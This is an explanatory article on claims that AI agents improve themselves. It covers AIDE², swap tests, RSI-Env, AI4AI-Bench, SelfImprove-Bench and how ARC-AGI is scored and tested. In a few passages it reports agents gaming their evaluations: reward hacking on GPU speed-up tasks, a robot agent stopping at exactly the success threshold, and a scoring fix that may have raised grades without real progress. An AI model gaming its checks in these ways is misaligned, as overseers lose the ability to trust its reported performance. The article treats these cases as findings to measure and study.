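| FML-Bench (machine learning research code), % | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. Version 85 beat the original on all four benchmarks, each time by more than twice the standard error of the difference. Selection among 99 candidates cannot explain these gains, because nobody used these benchmarks to select. Version 85 was also far ahead of the production agent on ALE-Bench, but on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench the two were close enough that the difference could be noise.

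The weather result comes from a single task with three attempts. In all three, versions 47 and 85 found the same family of changes to the forecasting program, while the original and the production agent came close to it at most once. The evolved agents seem to have become more reliable at finding a good solution to this task, but one task cannot show whether the same is true of other tasks. The external tests cover only the run with seven acceptances, so they do not show whether another run would produce an equally good agent.

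The changes make the gain easier to believe. The original agent put the full history of its earlier attempts into every prompt. Version 85 used a short summary instead, so by the end of a run on ALE-Bench or FML-Bench, its prompts were about 50 times smaller. When the budget was set in dollars, smaller prompts left money for more attempts. Version 85 also divided its effort among several strategies instead of always refining the best solution so far.

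Some of the other changes had little effect or had nothing to do with research skill. One was a rule meant to stop the agent from picking solutions that scored high by luck, but when Weco replayed it over the external test runs, it never changed a choice. Another fixed a scoring script that crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. The fix was legitimate, but it changed the scoring of one development task, so it may have raised the grade without making the agent better at research.

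The agents also became less prone to reward hacking. Weco asked them to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors, then inserted the results into real training code. It counted a case as reward hacking if more than half of the measured speed-up disappeared there, or if the program crashed. The share fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) for the original agent to 32% (12 of 38) for version 85. The production agent's share was 39%. Weco had not set up the search to reduce reward hacking and could not identify which rewrites were responsible.

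### The ignition test

Weco's production agent wrote every rewrite during the eight-day run and was itself never changed. In AIDE², therefore, a fixed improver produced a better research agent. The recursive step would be to let an improved agent run the outer loop and test whether it does so better than the production agent.

Weco's ignition test is a swap test. Version 47 and the production agent each rewrote an agent that started as version 47. Each had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 when version 47 wrote the rewrites and 0.782 when the production agent did.

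The average for version 47 reached its final range after roughly 20 steps, compared with 40 for the production agent, which might mean that version 47 finds improvements sooner. With only three runs of each agent, Weco drew no conclusion from this difference and said only that version 47 was not obviously worse. The final grades were development scores because Weco judged it too expensive to test every resulting agent on the outside benchmarks.

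The near tie may also reflect a limit on how far this kind of editing can raise the grade on these tasks. The main run ended at 0.778, so three different arrangements all finished close to 0.78. If the limit is near there, even a much better improver could not have scored much higher. A swap test from a weaker starting agent would have been more informative, though it would not have cost less.

### When only the internal score rises

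Outside tests confirmed a gain in AIDE², but other studies show why such confirmation shouldn't be assumed. Chen and colleagues found 24 studies whose own results included a development gain that shrank or disappeared elsewhere. In Zhou's experiment, described earlier, a model's own judge passed more and more of the model's answers while accuracy stayed at 20%.

A robotics study by Jiaming Wang used much stricter checks. The system kept a change to the robot's skills only if it passed repeats of earlier situations, paired trials in new scenes and a held-out task. Over 123 rounds, changes kept passing, but the robot never completed the task it was meant to learn.

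One cause was the test for whether the robot had reached an object, which counted any position within a set distance of the target as a success. The agent learned to stop at exactly that distance. The people running the study also repaired the harness about twice for every skill change the system accepted, so the system did not produce even the accepted changes alone.

More often, the system also improves on held-out tasks, but by much less than on the tasks used during development. The Mendel Gödel Machine, another coding agent that rewrites itself, raised its score on 60 development tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%. It gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out sets of software repair tasks. In the same study, the agent produced by an earlier method lost 3.4 points on one of those sets. In *RRSI*, a study of agents that edit their harness, the variant with the highest development score, 92.8,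 scored within a point of the original harness on unfamiliar tasks.

Gains can also run out. ECG-RSI, which trains a model to read heart recordings, cut the error rate on its feedback data from about 40% to 21% over three rounds. Its average gains on seven external benchmarks were 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when scores fell on three of the seven. Judged only by the feedback data, the system would have seemed to be still improving at a good pace.

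These 24 cases do not give a failure rate. Six of them concern a rival method or a variant rather than the system the researchers were proposing. But there could also be many more cases, because 64 of the 90 studies in the main count did not report development and outside scores in a way that would reveal a disagreement. The researchers who did report a disagreement at least ran the test and published the result.

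### Whether agents can improve training itself

All the gains in the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² came from changes to the code around a fixed model. A system that builds better successors would probably also have to improve how models learn. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current agents can do that.

Chi and colleagues selected ten research projects, each with its own training algorithm or other way of producing a model. One trains an agent by trial and error, another makes a model forget specific material, and another removes weights from a finished model. For each project, an AI agent had four hours and one graphics processor to rewrite the code. It could test ideas against a quick substitute measure but had no access to the final measure. Chi and colleagues then ran the rewritten code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model. They did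 the same with the original code.

Because the ten projects use different measures, they put every result on one scale. A model that has learned nothing useful scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. Above 0.1, the score is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{\text{improvement over the original}}{\text{distance from the original to a perfect result}}$$

Six AI systems, run at various levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts in total, with an average score of 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 0.250 and closing about a sixth of the distance to a perfect result. In 124 attempts, the agent left the project with a worse algorithm than it started with, or with no working algorithm.

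The scale may make the agents look weaker than they are. A perfect score on a text-prediction project requires predicting every word with certainty, which no model can do. Many of the 124 failures were very small, with scores of 0.098 or 0.099, and some are probably noise because each configuration attempted each project only once. It is fairer to say that the agents often changed little and sometimes changed a great deal.

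The large gains tended to come from rethinking the method. In one project, a model learned to solve puzzles by trial and error, and with the original algorithm it solved 17% of them. Several agents noticed that a program could calculate the best move in any position. They generated many puzzles, labelled each step with the correct move and trained the model to copy those moves. The model then solved every test puzzle. This approach depended on having an exact solver, which few research problems have.

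Chi and colleagues also had a language model sort the submissions by what they changed. Of the 263 it could classify, 141 changed only how the training ran, such as its length, its settings or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, and their average score was 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. More reasoning effort raised the share of submissions that changed how the model learned, from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, and raised the average score from 0.094 to 0.196.

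The stronger systems attempted bolder changes more often, so part of the difference in results reflects the system and not the choice to make bolder changes. *AI4AI-Bench* also measures a single step. Nobody used the improved algorithms to train a new agent and then asked that agent to improve them further, so the benchmark tests an ability that recursive self-improvement would need, not the process itself.

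### Gains on one test, losses on another

In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) let the updated system take over. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, in a very simple harness. The system could edit the harness, create training data and retrain the model. Once it submitted a new version that ran properly, that version continued the work with its predecessors' notes and experiments. Each run had up to ten three-hour rounds.

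In four of these runs, the system received either a broad goal or no particular direction, and it had no access to benchmark scores. Qu and colleagues accepted every new version that was valid and ran, and measured ability separately. Because scores did not affect which versions were kept, this method avoids selecting versions that scored well by chance.

| Goal | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | SimpleQA (facts) |
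|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| No particular direction | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Better reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Better use of tools | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Better knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |

In the knowledge run, the system first changed its harness, which raised SimpleQA accuracy from 82.0% to 85.0%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and retrained the model on them, and accuracy reached 88.0%. Over the same run, accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by 12.2 points, although the system's instructions were to preserve its other abilities. Qu and colleagues would have missed this drop if they had tested only factual knowledge.

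Some of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. AIME has 30 problems, so a rise of 3.3 points is one more problem solved, and the 2.2-point gain on Terminal-Bench is two more tasks out of 89. The fall on GPQA Diamond is harder to attribute to random variation between attempts, which would move the average by only about 2 points with 198 questions and three attempts at each. But there was only one run for each goal, so a second knowledge run might have produced a different result.

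Qu and colleagues describe the knowledge run as sustained recursive improvement. The run is evidence that gains accumulated over two updates, but it doesn't show that the updated system was a better improver. Nobody asked the original system to write training examples from the same starting point, and it might have written 48 equally good ones.

They did compare the system with outside improvers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, two much stronger models, each tried to improve the same starting system, and neither did consistently better than the small model did on itself. In the run aimed at tool use, for example, Sol's changes lowered the GPQA Diamond score by 10.7 points. But the stronger models also stopped much sooner. Sol used little more than an hour of its 30-hour allowance in each run and Astra used between four and seven hours, while the small model used at least 24. The comparison therefore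 mixes the quality of an improver with how long it keeps working, so it does not clearly count against Good's assumption that a more capable machine will be better at designing machines.

In all 12 runs without benchmark feedback, including those led by the outside models, the final system did worse than the original on at least one of the four benchmarks. When Qu and colleagues did provide feedback, by naming SimpleQA as the target and letting the system request its scores, accuracy still fell from 82.0% to 65.6%.

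*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used games to measure how far a gain spreads to other tasks. Games let the researchers generate new tasks of known difficulty, which is hard to do with real work. They tested three methods that improve an agent without retraining its model. *ACE* maintains a written playbook of lessons, *AHE* revises the prompt, tools and harness, and *HyperAgents* includes an improver that edits the agent's code. Agents using each method practised on each of six games, giving 18 combinations.

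Xu and colleagues express each gain as a share of the room that was left for improvement:

$$\text{HCI} = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{reference}} - s_{\text{before}}}$$

An agent that improves from 0.150 to 0.436, where the reference score is 1, has closed about a third of the gap. Measuring change as a share of the gap exaggerates losses near the top of the scale. One agent's fall from 0.903 to 0.728 comes out as −179%, because its gap was only 0.097 to begin with.

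Of the 18 combinations, 16 improved on new instances of the same game at the same difficulty, 14 on harder instances, and only nine on a different game that called for the same main ability, such as planning or reasoning. All three methods transferred some gains from the game Hero to the game Sweepmine, but all three got worse in the reverse direction. An agent that *HyperAgents* had improved on a combat game even did better on a farming game than one it had improved on the farming game itself.

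Xu and colleagues also gave the agents earlier tasks again during practice, and scores were lower than the first time in eight of the 18 combinations. Some of these drops were small enough to be noise, and two of the games had only five test tasks each. On one of those two games, *AHE* improved on new instances at the original difficulty, but its scores fell on both the repeated tasks and the harder ones. A before-and-after test using only one of these three sets would have shown either a clear improvement or a clear decline, depending on the set.

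## How ARC-AGI works and how to run a before-and-after test on it

The experiments described so far mostly measured skill at particular kinds of work, such as repairing software or training models. A chatbot's claim to reason more deeply is broader. ARC-AGI is better suited to testing such a claim because its designer, the AI researcher François Chollet, wanted to separate intelligence from skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knows beforehand (its priors), how much relevant information it receives about the tasks (its experience), and how far the tasks differ from anything it has met (generalization difficulty).

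Suppose two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000. A chess test would give them equal scores, but by Chollet's definition the first person showed more intelligence in getting there. Developers can similarly "buy" skill for an AI system with more training data, according to *ARC-AGI Series* by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark and that Chollet co-founded in 2024. A high level of skill doesn't show how well a system would handle a problem its developers did not foresee.

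ARC-AGI is therefore designed to keep both priors and experience small. Its tasks require no language or facts about the world, only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children acquire very early: that objects persist, how to count a few things, what symmetry looks like, and what is inside or outside. Each task has its own rule and gives only a few examples of it. However, these limits apply only to what the tasks require. A language model may have trained on many similar puzzles, and that possibility causes most of the difficulty in interpreting its scores.

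### A small puzzle

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each task has a few pairs of colored grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Here is an invented example, smaller than most real ones. Each number stands for a color, and 0 is the background.

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&0&0\\0&0&3\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\2&0&3\end{bmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{bmatrix}0&4&0\\0&0&0\\0&6&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&4&0\\0&6&0\end{bmatrix}$$

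The first pair fits more than one rule. Perhaps every colored cell moves to the bottom row. The second pair rules that out, because the 4 stops in the middle row, above the 6. Both pairs fit the rule that colored cells fall straight down until they reach the bottom or land on another colored cell. In the test grid below, the two 1s each drop by one row and the 8 lands on the 5:

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&8\\1&0&0\\0&0&5\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&8\\1&0&5\end{bmatrix}$$

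The grader compares the submitted grid with the stored answer. A grid with eight of nine cells correct scores zero, and a random guess among ten colors has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting all nine right. A chatbot that explains its answer eloquently but leaves the 8 in the top row also scores zero. Explanations don't count, so a model judge's bias toward long or confident prose cannot affect the score.

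### Three versions

| | Version 1 (2019) | Version 2 (2025) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Infer a rule from pairs of grids | The same, with several rules that interact | Work out the rules and goal of a small game by playing it |
| Public | 400 training and 400 evaluation tasks | Training tasks and an evaluation set | 25 games |
| Semi-private | 100 tasks | 120 tasks | 55 games |
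| Private | 100 tasks | 120 tasks | 55 games |
| Score | Share of tasks solved | Share of tasks solved | Actions used, relative to people |

A 2020 competition exposed a weakness in version 1. The best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but the entries together solved 49%. Most of the successful entries used brute force, trying huge numbers of combinations of simple grid operations to find one that fitted the examples. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) concluded in *ARC-AGI-2* that nearly half the tasks might reward computing power rather than the abstract reasoning they wanted to measure.

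Developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score on version 1 stayed at around 34%. Scores then jumped when researchers built systems that adapt to each task as they work on it, for example by generating long chains of reasoning. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76%, or 88% at roughly 100 times the cost.

For version 2, the designers kept the grids but combined several rules in one task. In one example, the test-taker must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the colored objects inside it, and fit each one into a hole of the same shape. People needed 2.7 minutes on average. The designers kept a task only if at least two people had solved it, so the "100%" that ARC Prize lists for humans applies to the panel as a whole. Individuals solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline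 surpassed (updated)* calls the label misleading and argues that the technical paper implies a figure of about 53%.

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the fixed examples with games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the instructions to the AI are little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The AI has to discover what the keys do, what counts as winning, and how to get there. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

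The designers again say that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two people solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten players who tried one game finished it, while only two of fourteen finished another.

### How version 3 counts actions

An action in version 3 is one move in the game. Reasoning and other internal steps are free. If people need $h$ actions to complete a level and the AI needs $a$, its score for the level is

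$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

In the examples in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, people need 10 actions to complete a level. An AI that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%. In an official run, however, the last AI would score zero on the level, because the paper says that runs stop after five times the human number of actions, which here is 50. The paper's formula applies the 115% cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%, but its text and the current documentation both put the maximum at 115%.

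The human figure, $h$, comes from people who played the game for the first time. ARC Prize ranks everyone who completed the level from fewest actions to most and takes the upper median, which is the third-best player out of four or five. Because this leaves out people who never completed the level, $h$ describes a typical successful player rather than a typical person.

Until April 2026, ARC Prize used the second-best player instead. On some levels, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest possible number of actions out of reach, and this bad luck could dominate a player's score because the baseline was so demanding. ARC Prize switched to the median on April 14 and raised the cap from 100% to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The higher cap lets a very efficient result on one level make up for a poor result on another. ARC Prize estimates that the two changes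 raised scores by about half a point.

The effect on a single level can be much larger. If the second-best player needed 8 actions and the median player 12, an AI that takes 24 scores 11% under the old rule and 25% under the new one for the same play. This is a criterion change. Anyone who compares a score from March 2026 with a later one has to recalculate the older score first.

A game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. Suppose an AI completes the first three levels of a five-level game and uses twice as many actions as people each time. Its score for the game is

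$$\frac{(1 + 2 + 3) \times 0.25}{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5} = 10\%$$

If it had played those three levels perfectly, it would have scored 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

Forum user momom2 complains that the score is close to a yes-or-no answer, because squaring the ratio heavily penalizes anything short of human efficiency and the cap gives no credit for anything beyond it. The complaint is fair for the lower part of the scale. An AI that completed every level of every game in twice the human number of actions would score 25%, which looks as if it failed most of the benchmark. A before-and-after comparison on version 3 should therefore report the number of completed levels as well as the score.

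### Who sees the tasks, and who checks the scores

Anyone can download the public tasks with their answers. ARC Prize keeps the rest hidden, but it cannot test a company's model without sending tasks to the company's servers. It uses the semi-private set for these tests, and the company must agree not to retain any data. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* says that tasks may still leak over time. ARC Prize uses the private set to decide the annual competition, and only a few trusted parties have access to it.

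ARC Prize produces official scores by running models itself on the semi-private set, so companies cannot choose which tasks to report or how to prompt the model. ARC Prize says it does not treat self-reported scores as comparable because such choices differ. Three outside academics review the testing method, but not each result. AI companies are among ARC Prize's donors, but its policy gives them no access to hidden tasks and no say over publication. ARC Prize tests each configuration only once, so a difference of a few points between two official scores may be chance.

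A perfect score on public tasks can mean very little. The designers of version 3 released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which does not verify results by default, lists a system called Tycho at 100% on the same games. Tycho builds and tests a model of each game, so it may well be a good system, but its score on the public games does not distinguish it from the replay program.

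Someone who believes their own chatbot has improved is unlikely to get an official test, because ARC Prize mostly tests models from large commercial providers and selects only exceptional open-source submissions from anyone else.

### Leaks, practice and saturation

Information about hidden tasks can leak even if nobody publishes them. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks from version 1, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that competitors received about 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals almost nothing, but teams that keep whichever changes raise their score will gradually fit their programs to those 100 tasks, as happened on the Kaggle leaderboards described earlier.

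ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. The public tasks are more exposed, so a shrinking gap can be a sign that the semi-private set has become exposed too. For submissions it verifies, ARC Prize accepts a gap of up to 10 points on version 1, 3 on version 2 and 15 on version 3. On version 3, it is unclear which set should produce higher scores, because the paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while the current testing policy describes them as harder.

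A model can also gain from practice without having seen any hidden tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls this "knowledge-dependent overfitting". The hidden tasks in versions 1 and 2 resemble the public ones, and a program can check any answer to a grid puzzle. A developer can therefore have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that produced correct answers. After millions of such puzzles, a new task may be so close to one the model has practiced that it has little left to work out.

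Chollet and colleagues cite a line from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, which referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These labels match ARC-AGI's color code, but the prompt contained only numbers, with no mention of the benchmark or any colors. This is good evidence that the model knew the format, but it doesn't show how much the knowledge raised its score. The researchers say they cannot measure the effect or tell whether the developers intended it.

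A much smaller model gives some idea of what practice can achieve. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, describes a model with 75 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading chatbot. The company's researchers trained it from scratch on ARC data alone, and it solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in version 1. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one processor. The same approach solved about 17% of tasks in version 2, so practice seems to help much less when tasks combine rules. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on competing definitions of artificial general intelligence, raises the worry that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

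Version 3 was meant to make practice less useful, but one result has already raised the question of whether practice helped. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, up from the previous record of 7.8%. ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, and compares the result with Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 only tied with two rivals on Witness, and it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot identify what Anthropic trained on. Better reasoning and practice could both have contributed to the record score.

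Even without leaks or practice, a test stops being useful when scores approach the top. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on version 1 and 90.4% on version 2. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reportedly gives that model 98.5% and 95.0%, by the company's own figures. A score of 95% on version 2 leaves six of 120 tasks unsolved, so even a large improvement in reasoning could add at most five points. Version 3 may soon have the same problem, since ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.9% in one harness, though 62.7% in another.

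### Setting up a before-and-after test

A user might say that a week of conversation has taught a chatbot to reason better. Chatting doesn't change the model's weights, so any lasting improvement must be in saved text. The user can test the claim by copying out that text and giving the same model the same puzzles with and without it.

Everything else has to stay the same, because several other changes could raise the score.

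| Keep the same | A rise could otherwise come from |
|---|---|
| Model version | A newer model that the company has switched to |
| Harness and basic prompt | Better tools or instructions |
| Attempts per puzzle | More chances to be right |
| Reasoning setting and token budget | More computation on each puzzle |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a token budget limits how many it may use. The reasoning setting alone can change a score substantially. In one harness, ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 17.5% on version 3 with the "low" setting and 62.7% with the highest. A chatbot app may change such settings without notice, so it is safer to test through a developer interface that lets the tester name an exact model version.

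Before running any puzzles, the tester should choose which ones to use, preferably at random, and write down the list and the planned comparison. The chosen puzzles must not have appeared in the conversations that produced the saved text, because the text may then contain the answers.

Each puzzle then needs a fresh session, with no memory except the text under test, or the model may use what it learned from one puzzle on the next. Alternating between the original and "improved" states protects the comparison against a change in the company's service during the test. A home test can allow two attempts at each test grid, as ARC Prize does, and count the grid as solved if either attempt matches exactly. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, as it does on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*.

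The test also needs a third state, in which the model receives irrelevant text of the same length, such as an encyclopedia article about canals. Adding several pages to a prompt may change how a model works through a puzzle, whatever the pages are about. The improved state has to score higher than both of the others, because if the article raises the score as much as the saved text does, nothing the chatbot learned during the week explains the gain.

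The original state should solve about half the puzzles, so that there is room for both gains and losses. A real improvement is hard to detect when the starting score is near the top. A model that already solves 114 of 120 puzzles would have to solve all six remaining ones and lose none to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. Very low scores are also a problem. Chollet and colleagues do not treat scores under 5% on version 2 as meaningful, because a system can get a few tasks right by accident.

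Today's strongest models may need a lower reasoning setting or harder puzzles to get a mid-range score on version 2. The tester should find the right setting or difficulty with a separate set of practice puzzles. The tester should not select puzzles that the original state just failed and reuse those failures as the "before" score. Some of the failures would have been bad luck, so the score would rise on a second try even if nothing had changed.

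### Working out the result

Suppose the original state solves 48 of 120 puzzles and the improved state solves 60. These totals don't show how many puzzles changed from failed to solved, or how many changed from solved to failed.

| | Improved state solves | Improved state fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original state solves | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Original state fails | 20 | 52 | 72 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 120 |

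As in the earlier comparison of 12 wins against 4, only the puzzles on which the two states differ count. There are 28 of them, and each would be a coin toss if the saved text made no difference. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8, in either direction, is

$$p = 2 \times \sum_{k=20}^{28} \binom{28}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{28} \approx 0.036$$

Here $\binom{28}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose which $k$ of the 28 puzzles are gains. The doubling allows for the possibility that the text makes the model worse.

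A tester who had only the totals would have to treat the two runs as unrelated, like the scores of two groups that took different tests. The solve rates are 40% and 50%, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55 \times \left(\frac{1}{120} + \frac{1}{120}\right)} \approx 0.064$$

where 0.45 is the average solve rate. The gain of 10 points is then only 1.56 standard errors, which gives a $p$ of about 0.12. The result looks weaker because this method allows for the possibility that one run happened to get easier puzzles. Both runs had the same puzzles, so the paired test is the right one.

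A $p$ of 0.036 is still modest evidence. If one of the gains had been a loss, the split would have been 19 to 9 and $p$ would have been about 0.09. The approximate 95% interval for the true gain runs from 1.5 to 18.5 points, so the text might help a great deal or hardly at all. A second test on 120 new puzzles would be more informative than further analysis of the first. It would also protect against a tester who had tried several versions of the text and reported the best.

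A test with 120 puzzles will usually miss small improvements. If the saved text added 3 points and the two states disagreed on a similar share of puzzles, the tester would need roughly 2,000 puzzles for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. A 120-puzzle test that detects no gain is therefore evidence against a large improvement, but it cannot rule out a small one.

### What the result can support

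Most people who run such a test will have to use public puzzles, and the model's training data may have included both the puzzles and their answers. A score of 50% on them is therefore poor evidence that the model would solve half of a set of new puzzles. The comparison between states is more reliable because both use the same weights, so any memorized answers are available to both. A difference between their scores can still show that the saved text affects performance.

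Puzzles that the model has memorized make the test less sensitive, because the results will be the same in both states. If the saved text mentions ARC-AGI or contains worked examples, it may also help the model recall answers it has already seen. New puzzles solve both problems. They should be written by someone who has not read the saved text, and at least two other people should solve them to check that they make sense. Anyone who publishes a result on public tasks should follow ARC Prize's request to state which data they used, how they tested, and that ARC Prize has not verified the score.

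If the improved state passes, the tester has support for the product claim that this model solves more puzzles of this kind with the saved text than without it. The gain may not extend to other work, as the knowledge run in *RSI-Env* showed. The test also can't show who produced the improvement. For example, the user may have thought of advice in the text such as "check your rule against every example before answering".

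The test does not support any of the process claims, because it compares only two states from a single week. ARC-AGI does not measure whether a system has become better at improving itself. In September 2026, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement in future benchmarks.

A tester could still build a swap test out of the same puzzles. Two versions of the chatbot, one with its text from the first day and one with its text from the seventh, would each study the same practice puzzles on the same budget and write a page of advice for solving them. The original model would then attempt the same held-out puzzles once with each page. If it solved clearly more with the later version's advice, and the result held when the tester repeated the whole procedure, the user would have evidence that the chatbot had become a better improver.

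## Claimed self-improvement tested on ARC-AGI

Several developers have cited ARC-AGI scores as evidence that their systems improve themselves. The parts that change range from a model's weights to the notes it keeps, and many developers scored their own systems. SOAR is the best documented because its developers published results from several stages and ran controls.

### SOAR

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, a system that has language models solve the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 by writing Python programs. For each puzzle, SOAR has a model write 3,000 programs and runs them on the puzzle's examples. It then shows the model where those programs went wrong and has it write 3,000 repairs. SOAR chooses the answer by a weighted vote, in which programs that fit more of the examples count more.

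This search leaves the model unchanged. The model learns afterwards, when SOAR trains it on the attempts. At first the model finds no correct program for most puzzles, so training on successes alone would give it little to learn from. SOAR therefore treats a failed program as the correct answer to a different puzzle. If a program should have made colored cells fall to the bottom but moved them to the left, SOAR runs it on the original grids and stores the results as the outputs of a new "move left" puzzle. It then trains the model on that puzzle, with the program as the solution. The model also trains on repairs that worked, and the next round of search uses the trained model.

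Over four rounds on the 400 public training puzzles, the share solved rose by 19 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. Smaller models gained most in the early rounds, and the gains tended to slow later. These are development scores, because SOAR used the answers to those puzzles to choose its training data. Scores on the 400 public evaluation puzzles are more informative, because Pourcel and colleagues made their design choices on the training puzzles to avoid fitting the method to the evaluation set.

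| Model (B = billion parameters) | Search only | Trained on its own attempts | Trained on all five models' attempts | After two more rounds on the evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Coder 7B | 14.3% | 19.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen Coder 14B | 19.9% | 24.5% | 39.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen Coder 32B | 25.3% | 28.0% | 41.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen 72B | 25.6% | 34.6% | 39.8% | 44.9% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 26.3% | 28.5% | 40.1% | 45.5% |

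The scores of 33.0% to 41.1% are the cleanest evidence, since the models had not yet trained on the evaluation puzzles. In the last two rounds, each model wrote programs for those puzzles and trained on some of those programs, chosen by how well they fitted the puzzles' examples. The models had no access to the answers, and the best entries in ARC Prize's contests also adapt to the test puzzles this way, but the puzzles were no longer held-out tasks once the models had trained on them. The headline score of 52% comes from a vote among the programs of all five models, which together made 30,000 attempts at each puzzle.

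In the table, the smallest model gained less than 6 points from its own attempts and another 13 when it could also learn from the other four models. The comparison is not quite fair, because a model's own data came from one round and the pooled data came from all rounds. Even so, much of what the smaller models learned probably came from other models, which makes it questionable to call their gains self-improvement.

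Extra computation does not explain the gains. Without training, the 7B model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle. After one round of training, it did clearly better than the untrained model with the same number of attempts, and still did better when Pourcel and colleagues accounted for total computation. Wholesale memorization is also unlikely, because the untrained models solved only 1% to 2.5% of the evaluation puzzles on a single try.

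SOAR therefore has good support for a product claim on version 1, though the researchers scored it themselves on public puzzles. ARC Prize gave the work second place in its 2025 paper awards, but the award is not a verified score. Process claims also have some support, because scores on the training puzzles rose over several rounds and the procedure worked for five different models.

It is less clear whether SOAR became better at improving itself. In one experiment with the 14B model, Pourcel and colleagues took programs from the untrained model and had either an untrained or a trained model repair them, with 3,000 repairs each. The untrained model's repairs brought the share of solved puzzles to 34.8%, and the trained model's brought it to 42.9%. This was not a proper swap test, because the models were improving answers to puzzles rather than SOAR itself, and the trained model had learned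 from those same puzzles. A proper swap test would train two fresh copies of the base model, one on attempts from an early round and the other on the same number of attempts from a late round. If the second copy solved more evaluation puzzles, that would show that the later model produced better training data.

### Poetiq

The company Poetiq calls its system recursive and self-improving. Unlike SOAR, the system has a verified score on hidden puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) tested Poetiq's software on ARC-AGI-2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model alone solved 31% of the semi-private tasks at $0.81 per task, and with Poetiq's software it solved 54% at $31 per task. Poetiq reports a similar improvement with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task.

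Poetiq's earlier score of about 61% came from public tasks. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* treats drops of this kind as a sign that models still remember public data. That may explain part of the 7-point drop, but the drop could also easily be chance, because each set has only about 120 tasks. For two scores in this range on equally hard sets of that size, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points. The 23-point gain over the plain model is too large to attribute to chance.

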